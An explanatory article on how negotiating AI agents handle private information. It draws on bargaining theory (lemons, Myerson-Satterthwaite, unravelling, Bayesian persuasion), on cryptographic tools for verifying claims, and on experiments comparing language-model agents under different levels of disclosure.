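# How AI agents disclose, prove and verify private information

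## Why agents with private information fail to agree

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and can send messages, make offers and use tools. When agents of different principals trade or negotiate, each usually knows things the other does not, such as what a deal is worth to its side, how good its goods are, whom it acts for, and what it will do once the deal is signed. Economists call this private information, and they call the specific private information a party holds, such as its actual valuation of the deal, the party's type. Researchers were studying how such parties can share what they know, and how others can check it, decades before AI agents existed. They did so mainly in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and in mechanism design, the part of game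 theory that works out rules of exchange. Cryptography has since added more tools.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define information asymmetry as interacting agents having different levels of information relevant to a joint action. It can arise even between agents that share a goal, because they have too much information to share or too little time to share it. It can also arise because information is valuable and an agent has a strategic reason to withhold it. Hammond and colleagues expect this second cause to become the more important one as AI systems grow more capable.

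Suppose a courier firm wants to sell a used van, a bakery wants to buy one, and each sends an agent to negotiate. The firm won't take less than $4,000, and the bakery won't pay more than $6,000. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) calls these limits reservation prices, the range between them the zone of possible agreement, and the $2,000 difference the gain from trade. Any price inside the range would leave both the firm and the bakery better off. The sale can still fall through for either of two standard reasons, even if no one makes a mistake.

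A mechanism is any set of rules that turns what the agents do into an outcome, such as who gets the van and who pays what. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own. When types are private, "better" means better on average over the types the other side might have. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) sets out the standard tests for a mechanism. It is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for every agent to report its type honestly. It is individually rational if no agent, knowing its own type, expects to do worse by taking part than by staying away. It is ex post efficient if the van changes hands exactly when the bakery values it more than the courier firm does.

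The revelation principle extends these tests from mechanisms in which people report their valuations to any equilibrium of any bargaining game. For each such equilibrium, one can build a second mechanism in which each side reports its private information. The mechanism computes what an agent with that information would have done in the original game and carries out the result. An agent with a reason to lie to the second mechanism would already have had a reason to abandon its strategy in the original game. A proof that no mechanism in which agents report honestly can reach some outcome therefore also rules out reaching it through haggling, auctions or long exchanges of chat messages.

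### Hidden quality

Suppose first that the courier firm knows the van's condition and the bakery does not. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this alone can close a whole market. Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 14*, give a simple version of the example. A van's quality q is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A seller values a van of quality q at q, and a buyer values it at 1.5q. If 1 stands for $10,000, the courier firm's van has a quality of 0.4. Every van ought to be sold, since a buyer always values it 50% more than its owner does.

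At any price p, owners offer their vans only if q is no higher than p, so the quality on offer runs from 0 to p and averages p/2. That average is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, so a buyer who pays p loses a quarter of the price on average. At $4,000, the least the courier firm would accept, the vans on offer are worth an average of $3,000 to the bakery. Cutting the price does not help, because each cut leads the owners of the best remaining vans to withdraw them. At $3,000, the average worth to the bakery falls to $2,250. No van sells at any positive price, so the whole gain from trade is lost, even though the average van is worth $2,500 more to a buyer than to its owner.

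Two comparisons in Georgiadis's notes show that trade collapses only when one side knows q and the other has to guess it. If both sides can see q, they trade at some price between q and 1.5q. If neither side can see it, the average van is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so every van sells at a price in between.

Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the sales that honest dealers never make because buyers cannot tell them from the rest. The courier firm in the example has told no lie and still cannot sell. Akerlof also listed institutions that develop in response: guarantees, which move the risk onto the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time; and licences for doctors, lawyers and barbers.

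Akerlof considered only a single market price, but a menu of contracts or a questionnaire would not restore trade in the van market either. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) shows that when quality is uniform on 0 to 1 and the buyer values the good at less than twice what the seller does, the only incentive-compatible and individually rational mechanism is one with no trade. The owner of a bad van can claim any terms that would attract the owner of a good one, and paying the bad van's owner enough to be honest costs more than the trade brings in. (At a multiple of 2 or more, the difficulty disappears: a price of $10,000 brings out every van, and the average van is worth at least that much to the buyer.) So more talk is useless in the van market, and the remedy has to be evidence that a bad van's owner could not produce, or a penalty for owners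 caught lying.

### Hidden valuations

Now suppose both agents know the van's condition perfectly. Only their reservation prices are private, and what the bakery would pay doesn't affect what the van is worth to the courier firm. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that even this seemingly much milder problem has no complete solution.

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each party knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of its own. Each valuation lies in an interval with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap, so nobody can be certain beforehand that a worthwhile deal exists. Both parties are risk-neutral. Under these conditions, no mechanism is incentive compatible, individually rational and ex post efficient unless an outsider subsidizes it.

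The reason is easiest to see in a mechanism that makes honesty safe. If the bakery reports a higher value for the van than the courier firm does, the van is sold. The bakery pays the value the firm reported, and the firm receives the value the bakery reported. Neither agent's report can change its own price, only whether the sale happens, and honest reports ensure that the van is sold only when the bakery values it more. But if the bakery values the van at $6,000 and the firm values it at $4,000, the bakery pays $4,000 and the firm receives $6,000, so someone else must provide the other $2,000. The shortfall arises because the mechanism gives each agent the full $2,000 gain from trade, while the sale creates only $2,000 in total.

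An entry fee cannot cover the gap if values run from 0 to 1. The fee has to be low enough for the least eager type to stay in, and a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a value of 1 both expect to gain nothing, so the fee must be zero. Another design would not help, because Ausubel and colleagues show that every efficient and incentive-compatible mechanism gives each type the same expected payoff as some mechanism of this kind with a fixed fee. With both values uniform on 0 to 1, the smallest subsidy that restores efficiency is 1/6, the entire expected gain from trade.

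Without the subsidy, the outcome can be worked out exactly for one simple auction. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyzes a buyer and a seller who submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint; otherwise the seller keeps the good. When both values are uniform on 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b bids 2b/3 + 1/12. In this equilibrium, they trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4.

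In the van example, the courier firm's agent asks $5,167 and the bakery's agent bids $4,833, so a sale that would have created $2,000 of value does not take place. Yet against a buyer who follows the equilibrium strategy, the firm's agent does better by inflating its ask. An honest ask of $4,000 would sell the van 52.5% of the time at an average profit of $875, for an expected profit of $459. The inflated ask sells it only 35% of the time, but at an average profit of $1,750, for an expected profit of $613, a third more. The bakery's agent has the same incentive to bid low, and the two exaggerations together prevent a sale whenever the van is worth less than $2,500 more to the bakery than to the firm.

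The difference d between the two values has density 1 − d for positive d, so if every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The auction completes only the trades where d is at least 1/4, and starting the integral there gives 9/64. It therefore captures about 84% of the possible gain, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any individually rational bargaining game does better for these values. The auction completes a smaller share of the trades themselves. A worthwhile trade exists in half of all meetings, but only 9/32 of all meetings end in a sale, so 7/16 of worthwhile trades fail, all of them with gains below 1/4. An exchange where agents make many low-margin trades would therefore lose far more of its possible gain than the 84% figure suggests.

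The 84% figure does not hold for all distributions of values. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best feasible mechanism always captures at least half of the possible gain, and that for some distributions it captures barely more than half. Earlier work had placed this worst-case share between 0.317 and 0.736. They also note that optimal mechanisms tend to be complex and to depend heavily on the exact distributions, which a designer rarely knows. A profit-seeking intermediary reduces the gain further. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that, for uniform values, a broker who controls the channel maximizes its profit by allowing trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The total gain, including the broker's profit, is then half of what is possible.

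Efficient trade can be possible when one of the theorem's conditions doesn't hold. If everyone knows that the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, trading at a single price between them is efficient. A fixed price may also work if values can take only a few separate levels. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and the rule "sell at 2 if both agree" allows every trade that would benefit both. Ausubel and colleagues report that correlation between the two values can make efficient trade possible, and Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that sufficiently strong risk aversion or wealth effects can as well.

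Bringing in more traders is probably the most useful way for a designer to get around this problem. Ausubel and colleagues report that in a market with m buyers and m sellers, the amount by which each trader misreports shrinks in proportion to 1/m and the resulting loss in proportion to 1/m². *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a rule for such markets by the economist Preston McAfee. The rule is to work out the efficient set of trades, then, where necessary, drop the least valuable pair and use its bids to set the prices for everyone else. Each trader then does best by bidding honestly, and at most one trade is lost, the least valuable in the efficient set. This approach isn't available for a one-off contract between two firms.

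The theorem covers bargaining over any number of rounds. With more rounds, delay can replace outright failure as the source of loss, because a party shows that its limit is real by holding out. Real bargainers can make mistakes, but the theorem applies even to those who don't. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who reason only one or two steps about their counterpart instead of playing an equilibrium. In the sealed-offer auction, one-step reasoners bid too aggressively and lose more of the gain than equilibrium traders, while two-step reasoners bid too gently and lose less. Bergemann and colleagues found that even the strongest language models in their bargaining tournament left some gains unrealised.

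In the sealed-offer auction, the offers reveal the agents' values, so when a sale fails, the two agents can often see that a worthwhile deal was possible. Ausubel and colleagues put the chance of this at 7/32. The rules still require both agents to walk away. If they could reopen talks, each would anticipate this and bid differently from the start, and the equilibrium might not survive. The auction therefore performs as well as it does only if the agents can commit to not reopening talks.

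### Costly conflict

That ability to bind oneself is half of the best-known explanation of why disputes turn destructive. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight when war harms both sides. His argument also applies to lawsuits, strikes and price wars, and he notes the parallel with research on pretrial bargaining.

Suppose two parties dispute a divisible prize worth 1. If they fight, the first wins it with probability p, and fighting reduces their payoffs by c₁ and c₂ respectively, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth p − c₁ to the first party and 1 − p − c₂ to the second. Both prefer any peaceful split that gives the first a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This range has a width of c₁ + c₂, so it exists whenever fighting reduces either party's payoff, and we need to explain why the parties fail to settle within it. Saying that each was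 too optimistic, or misjudged the other's resolve, is not enough, because they could have shared their information first, and we would still need to explain why they didn't.

The first of Fearon's two main answers is that parties have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose the second party announces how hard it would fight before the first makes its demand, and the announcement is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. If the first party softened its demand after a tough announcement, every type of opponent would make one, and the first party would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that in any equilibrium where the first party does not choose at random among demands, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if there had been no announcement.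 In July 1914, for example, Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already written that there was certain to be some "blustering" in St Petersburg.

Sometimes a party could prove its claim, but showing the evidence would harm its own interests. States seldom publish war plans, since an enemy who knows a plan can prepare for it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had good reason to think its army was stronger than Russia supposed. Saying so would not have persuaded Russia, and showing the evidence could have helped Russia prepare. This problem is as common in business. The records that would prove the van's condition may also list the courier firm's customers.

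The other answer is that the parties cannot commit to a bargain. A bargain that suits both today may still be out of reach because one of them would have a reason to break it later and nothing would stop it. The courier firm might gladly open its trip records to the bakery's agent if it could trust the bakery to use them only for judging the van. But once the agent has read them, only the bakery's goodwill would keep it to that promise. This problem can remain even when both sides know each other's valuations and intentions perfectly well. Fearon considers a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing because side payments, linked issues or a lottery can usually create a compromise.

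### What changes when the parties are programs

An AI agent differs from a human negotiator in ways that affect both of these obstacles. Another party can, with permission, read its code and instructions. A principal can copy it and observe how the copy behaves in a thousand test negotiations. An operator can delete its memory after it inspects a secret, which is impossible with a human inspector. Hammond and colleagues name machine-readable code, cryptography and tools for interpreting a model's internal workings as reasons why AI systems may find it easier than people do to disclose private information and have it verified. The same properties can also expose information that a principal wants to keep private. A courier firm that obtained a copy of the bakery's agent could test offers on it to find the highest price the agent accepts.

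The agents in the lemons market and the sealed-offer auction already reason flawlessly, and their trades fail because each can gain by exaggerating. Hammond and colleagues therefore warn that general advances in AI may not solve bargaining failures by default. They think greater ability could help in one way, since stronger agents might manage the computation that has made some truthful mechanisms impractical.

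Letting the other side read an agent's code does not prove its principal's valuation either. Suppose the bakery shows the courier firm its agent's instructions, which set a limit of $4,500. The agent will obey that limit, but if the bakery expected the courier firm to read the instructions, it had good reason to set the limit below the most it would pay. The principal can misstate its valuation in the instructions just as the agent could in negotiation, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies. Facts for which there is evidence outside the principal's mind, such as a mileage reading, a bank balance or the identity of a program, are much better candidates for proof.

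Cryptography supplies most of the tools for proving claims about private information. A digital signature is a string computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, which shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. A garage can sign its inspection report on the van, and the courier firm's agent can then pass the report on but cannot alter it unnoticed. The signature does not show whether the report is true.

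A cryptographic commitment is a published string that fixes a value without revealing it, so its author cannot change the value later. If the two agents each publish a commitment to their offer before either reveals one, they can run a sealed-offer auction without a third party to hold the offers. The cryptographic commitment does not make the bakery pay, which would take a separate mechanism called a commitment device. A commitment device is anything that binds a party to future conduct in a way others can rely on, such as a deposit it forfeits if it backs out.

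An agent whose evidence would be damaging to show can use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The courier firm could prove that the garage's signed report puts the mileage below 100,000 kilometres without revealing the rest of the report.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is hardware that shields a running program even from the machine's owner. Attestation is a statement signed by that hardware about which program is running inside. With both, the courier firm could open its trip records to the bakery's agent after all. It would first use attestation to check that the enclave holds a version of the agent built to read the records, send out a single verdict on the van and erase everything else. The firm would then rely on the hardware's maker and its own reading of the program instead of the bakery's word.

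## Deciding what should be disclosed, and to whom

An agent can use signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves to prove many facts that it could otherwise only assert. Its principal still has to decide which of these facts the other side should learn. It makes sense to decide this before choosing a proof technology, because even a perfect proof harms the principal if the other side mainly uses the fact to raise its price.

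### What others could do with each fact

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using information about a counterpart to find trades that benefit everyone involved (value discovery) and using it to secure a larger share of the gain for oneself (value capture). The same fact often serves both. For example, if a buyer hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000, the buyer's agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learned it would know how far to push the price.

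A designer can therefore list the hidden facts and ask, for each one, who would do what with it. For the van sale, the answers might look like this:

| Hidden fact | Use that helps both sides | Use against its owner | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation: the most the bakery would pay | Finding out whether a deal is possible | Asking for a price just below it | Whether the two limits overlap |
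| Quality: the garage's report on the van | Agreeing on a price that fits the van | Bargaining down the price of a poor van | The report, to serious buyers |
| Data: the courier firm's trip records | Judging the wear on the engine | Approaching the firm's customers | A verdict computed from the records |
| Identity: whom the buying agent acts for | Checking that the buyer can pay | Charging a rich buyer more | Proof of funds first, the name at signing |
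| Intention: the bakery's plan to start a delivery service | Agreeing on terms that suit the plan | Starting a rival service first | A binding promise about the conduct that worries the seller |
| Weakness: the courier firm must sell by Friday | Arranging a quick handover | Holding back any offer until Thursday | Nothing to the buyer, but the deadline to a lender who could remove it |

For valuation and data, an agent can disclose a fact narrower than the hidden one that is enough for the helpful use but gives little help with the harmful one. Timing also matters, because the courier firm's deadline is dangerous only until the two sides have signed, while the trip records stay dangerous for years. The trip records are what accountants call proprietary information, which Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) defines as any information whose disclosure could change a firm's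 future earnings.

### Unravelling

An owner's freedom to stay silent may be less valuable than it seems. In verifiable disclosure, the holder of evidence can withhold it, but nobody can forge it. Suppose vans come in four equally common qualities, numbered 1 to 4, and buyers pay $1,000 for each unit of quality they expect. Every owner has a certificate of their van's quality and can show it for free, and buyers know all this.

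If every owner stayed silent, buyers would expect an average quality of 2.5 and pay $2,500. The owner of a quality-4 van can get $4,000 by showing the certificate, so that owner shows it. The remaining vans average 2, so the owner of a quality-3 van gains by showing its certificate too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the owner of a quality-2 van does the same. Buyers conclude that a silent owner has a van of quality 1 and pay $1,000. This chain of inferences is called unravelling.

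Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that might hold up to 100 apples. A seller who is forbidden to lie can still be vague, for instance by saying that the box holds at least six. Buyers should then conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Grossman showed that this argument works even for a monopolist who will never meet the customer again. He used it to question laws that force sellers to disclose, but not laws that forbid lying.

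Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman holds many pieces of data and may report any part of them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he withholds data only if the buyer will then value the product at least as highly as the full data warrant. A buyer who understands this strategy is right on average, so he cannot overrate some products without underrating others. But a salesman with an underrated product would reveal everything. The buyer therefore values every product as he would if he had seen all the data.

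Unravelling could fix the lemons market, because an owner with a free, unforgeable certificate can sell at a price that suits both sides. But it also reduces privacy. If agents can prove their principals' bank balances for free, a bakery with only $4,500 will prove its balance to keep the price down, and a bakery that declines will look richer. If a marketplace adds a free way to prove some fact, nearly everyone will probably end up having to prove it.

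Milgrom pointed out that the result requires a lot of the buyer, who must be able to tell that the seller is withholding something. He also studied a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. An agent that can read only fifty pages of a ten-thousand-page maintenance file is in a similar position to this buyer.

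### When silence survives

Showing evidence usually costs something, even if it is only a garage's fee. Suppose a van is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $10,000 to buyers, and proving its worth costs $500. Suppose also that owners have to sell, and that competing buyers bid the price up to the worth they expect. If all owners whose vans are worth less than some threshold stay silent, their vans are worth half the threshold on average, so they sell for that much. An owner whose van is worth exactly the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so the threshold minus $500 equals half the threshold. The threshold is therefore $1,000. In general, it is twice the cost of proof, so nobody discloses when proof costs $5,000 or more.

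Money spent on proof can be wasted. In this example, 90% of owners pay $500 each, an average of $450 per van, yet the same buyers get the same vans as they would without proof. If nobody could prove anything, every van would sell for $5,000 and owners as a group would keep that $450 per van. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal, and that a government should, if anything, subsidize sales without disclosure. Jovanovic cautioned that this seemed to depend on special features of his model. One such feature in this example is that every van would sell even without proof. In the lemons market, no van would sell without proof, so spending $500 on proof is worthwhile if it leads to a sale worth $2,000 to the buyer and seller together.

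In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show that full disclosure can persist despite a fixed cost if disastrously bad cases are common enough, because silence then looks too alarming. They also model costs that vary between firms, with each firm's cost known only to itself. Fitting this model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that costs were high on average and differed widely. The forecasts included many negative surprises, which a model with a single known cost would rule out. An outsider who does not know what disclosure would cost an agent should therefore read less into its silence.

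Dye studied a different obstacle, which is that the owner may have no evidence at all and cannot prove that it has none. Take the same vans, make proof free again, and suppose each owner has a certificate with probability 1/2, whatever the van's quality. Measure quality from 0 to 1, and let t be the threshold below which owners with certificates hide them. Two groups are then silent:

- Owners without certificates make up 1/2 of all owners, and their vans have an average quality of 1/2.
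- Owners who hide bad certificates make up t/2 of all owners, and their vans have an average quality of t/2.

The average quality of silent vans is therefore (1/4 + t²/4) divided by (1/2 + t/2), or (1 + t²)/(2 + 2t). An owner at the threshold gets the same price either way, so this average equals t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. If quality 1 is worth $10,000, a silent owner gets about $4,140. About 71% of all owners are silent, and 29% of those are hiding a certificate. They exploit what lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call the "benefit of doubt". The honest owners without certificates lose money, since their vans are worth $5,000 on average but sell for about $4,140.

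Some owners gain by staying silent even when missing evidence is rare. In the same equation, the threshold is 0.24 when 90% of owners hold certificates and 1/11 when 99% do. In the second case, the worst 9% of certificate holders can stay silent and pass for the 1% of owners who have no certificate. A designer gains more by making it possible to check whether evidence exists than by making evidence slightly more common. If garages had to enter every inspection in a public register, without the results, a seller could no longer pretend that the van had never been inspected.

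The owner may also choose the test. Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, lets a sender design a quality test that sometimes yields no evidence, and lets the sender pretend that it yielded none. When the test is unreliable enough, the sender picks one that shows only whether quality is above or below a threshold. A buyer's agent that receives a bare "pass" should ask who set the pass mark. (A yes-or-no proof can also serve an honest owner who wants to keep the details private.)

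Sellers can disclose the age as well as the quality of their data. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) considers sellers whose observations were exact when made but describe something that keeps changing. If the changing quantity tends to return to its average, a 31-day-old reading is worth almost as much as a 30-day-old one. Nobody will pay to prove the difference, so any cost of certification rules out full disclosure. Sellers with fresh data certify it, while those with stale data stay silent, and buyers cannot tell the silent sellers apart.

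Unravelling also requires a buyer who responds to every small increase in expected quality, but many agents only accept or reject. In the example with four qualities, suppose the price is fixed and the bakery buys only if it expects a quality of at least 3. Owners of vans of quality 2, 3 and 4 can all truthfully say that their van's quality is at least 2. The average of the three is 3, so the bakery buys. The owners of the better vans have no reason to say more, because they already have a sale, and the owner of the quality-2 van sells one the bakery would have refused had it known the quality. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies the general case, in which the receiver has finitely many actions.

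Finally, buyers may disagree about what counts as good news. De Meza (1984), in *Private disclosure*, found that a truthful monopolist never withholds socially valuable information from identical rational customers, but may reveal too little if customers have different preferences. A seller may also not know what buyers want. For example, a firm selling securities may not know whether buyers want more or less variable cash flow, and silence may then be its safest choice (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In that case, an agent could ask what the buyer wants before deciding what to show.

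### Committing to a disclosure policy

In all these cases the informed party sees its evidence before deciding what to show. It can often do better by committing to a disclosure policy before it sees the evidence. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow called the study of such policies Bayesian persuasion in their 2011 paper of that name, which uses a prosecutor and a judge as its example.

A prosecutor and a judge both know that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and can choose how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation fully reveals whether the defendant is guilty.

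The prosecutor's best investigation always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and returns it with probability 3/7 for an innocent one. The judge then hears "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of the time. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and is still right to convict. But the judge gains nothing from the investigation, because following it gives the correct verdict in 70% of cases, the same as acquitting everyone.

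The result depends on the prosecutor committing to a reporting policy before learning the truth. A prosecutor who could choose the report afterward would always report "guilty", and the judge would ignore it. A prosecutor who held unforgeable evidence but could withhold it would win convictions in 30% of cases, because the judge would take silence as a sign of innocence. An AI agent's operator could commit by fixing the disclosure policy in code that others can check. Other agents should then read the policy as carefully as the messages, because the prosecutor's scheme serves only the prosecutor even though every message in it is honest.

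A party that controls information can also use commitment to make threats credible. Tang and Subramanian (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games*, give a two-round example with an adviser who knows the state of the world and a receiver who has to act on it. In each round, the state determines which two of four actions are safe, and both parties lose 1,000 if the receiver picks an unsafe one. In the first round, one safe action gives the receiver 500 and the adviser 1, and the other gives the receiver 1 and the adviser 1.01. In the second round their interests coincide, and a safe action gives both the same amount, either 1 or 1.01. The adviser commits to revealing the state in the second round only if the receiver first picks the action the adviser prefers. The receiver gives up 499 in the first round to avoid having to guess in the second, which would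 leave it worse off by about 500 on average, and the adviser gains 0.01. Without commitment, the receiver wouldn't believe the threat, because carrying it out would also leave the adviser worse off by about 500.

Platforms that set prices have another reason to give buyers vague information. *Screening with Persuasion* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) studies a seller who controls both the prices and what buyers learn about their own valuations. The seller does best with a finite number of signals and products, even if valuations vary continuously. Buyers who know precisely how much a product suits them can hold out for a better deal, so coarse signals let the seller keep more of the surplus. A buyer's agent that relies on a marketplace's match scores may therefore be using information that the marketplace has made less precise to increase its profit.

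### When information does harm

A person deciding alone can't lose by learning more, because they can always ignore it. With several parties, learning more can hurt them, because each responds to what the others know. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist, described a simple case in 1971. Suppose the courier firm and the bakery each own an old van, and know that exactly one of the two engines will fail this winter. The repair will cost $4,000, and each engine is equally likely to fail. Both owners dislike risk, so they plan to sign an agreement to split the bill, with each paying $2,000. If a garage tests both engines and publishes the result before they sign, the owner of the sound engine has no reason to share the bill, and the other owner pays $4,000. Both owners would therefore have paid beforehand to prevent the test.

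The Hirshleifer effect is the loss of insurance that occurs when information about a risk is revealed before people can insure against it. The remedy is to sign the insurance contract before testing for the risk. A test that allowed a cheaper repair would have some value to set against the loss.

*The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) reports a related asymmetry in markets where each buyer receives a good or bad signal about an asset. Making the good signal more convincing always raises the total gain from trade, but making the bad signal more convincing lowers it beyond some point.

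Whether disclosure helps can depend on who receives the information and which facts are disclosed. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that wants to help a defender against an attacker. In one game, both players choose between two places to look for a treasure. A player who alone picks the right place gets 1 and the other gets 0; otherwise each gets 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender averages 3/4. If it has to tell both, the defender averages 1/2, the same as with no help. In another game with four equally likely situations, knowing the truth helps the defender in two and the attacker in the other two. Always publishing the truth leaves the defender's average at 1/2, but publishing it only in the two situations where it helps the defender raises the average to 3/4.

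Mattsson and colleagues' more surprising results show that an AI can harm the party it is trying to help. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which must choose a major attack, a minor attack or none. The attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. Now add an AI that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly, and whose only goal is to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But if the AI proves nothing, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which gives the defender −10. Adding the AI therefore lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5.

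This is unravelling again, but here it hurts the party with the evidence. The AI would do better if it always stayed silent, but it can't credibly promise to, because the AI has a reason to speak whenever the defender is strong. Private messages can also leave the defender worse off. In another game, the AI can tell only the defender which of two guesses is right. Without the AI, the defender declines to guess, the attacker responds to that, and the defender gets 3. With the AI, the attacker expects a correct guess and switches to a move that leaves the defender with 2.

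Both results show only that such games exist, and the size of the loss depends on the payoffs Mattsson and colleagues chose. Still, the conditions are ordinary. The opponent knows that the helper is there, and the helper decides case by case. An AI that could bind itself in advance to stay silent would restore the original payoffs. A principal whose agent can prove its financial strength might want to remove that ability before the negotiation starts and let the other side see that it is gone. Alternatively, the agent could disclose only after the other side has made a binding commitment to act in a certain way in return.

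### Disclosure among language-model agents

Theory assumes that agents draw the right inferences from what they learn, but language models may not. In December 2025, about seventy people let Claude agents bargain for them for a week in Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Erdogan and colleagues start from this example and ask how much such agents should know about each other. They ran ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through three kinds of market, usually with copies of the same model on all sides. They told each agent to maximize its own gain and varied only what it knew about the others.

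In the trade market, two agents exchanged two kinds of goods over at most eight messages. Each agent preferred the goods the other had plenty of. In the bargaining market, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item for two, four or six messages. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers simultaneously submitted one price each. The auction ranked the bids and asks, paired them, and completed a sale at the midpoint whenever the bid was at least the ask.

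Agents knew their own values throughout, and there were three levels of disclosure about the others:

- **Least:** nothing about the others' values, apart from a general range in bargaining.
- **Coarse:** in trade, which good the other agent preferred; in bargaining, whether a mutually profitable price existed; in the auction, the order of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost.
- **Full:** everyone's exact values and costs.

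Erdogan and colleagues set the true values, so they could measure outcomes exactly. In trade and auctions, realized performance is the percentage of the largest possible total gain that the agents achieved. In bargaining, it is 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)² for a sale at price p, where v is the buyer's value and c is the seller's cost. An even split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. With the van's limits of $4,000 and $6,000, a price of $5,000 would score 1 and a price of $5,900 would score 0.19. They also scored the best offer anyone made, or in auctions the pairs that the submitted prices would match, whether or not a sale followed. The difference between this score and realized performance measures how much value the agents found but failed to realize.

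More disclosure helped some models and hurt others:

| Market | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade (% of possible gain) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Bargaining, six messages (score) | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction (% of possible gain) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
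| | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

In trade, exact values helped the two models in the table that did poorly with rankings alone and hurt the two that were already near the maximum. The better traders could find few further gains, so exact values mostly helped them take a larger share of the existing ones. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's own gain while lowering the total. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to make such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 per negotiation to 1.50 under full disclosure. The second agent gained 11.1 percentage points and the first lost 22.5. These counteroffers don't fully explain the results, since GPT-6 Luna also made more of them and still did better overall.

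The advantage of coarse information faded as the task got harder. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, full disclosure improved the best offer for all ten models. It also improved the outcome for nine of them, while GPT-6 Sol's outcome barely changed. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum.

Grok 4.7's bargaining score fell sharply under full disclosure, even though the share of its negotiations that ended in a sale rose from 80% to 100%, which increased the total gain. The score fell because the gain was split unevenly, with sellers taking 98.7% when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second. A designer who cares only about completed trades would count this as a success. Full disclosure raised the six-message score for seven of the ten models.

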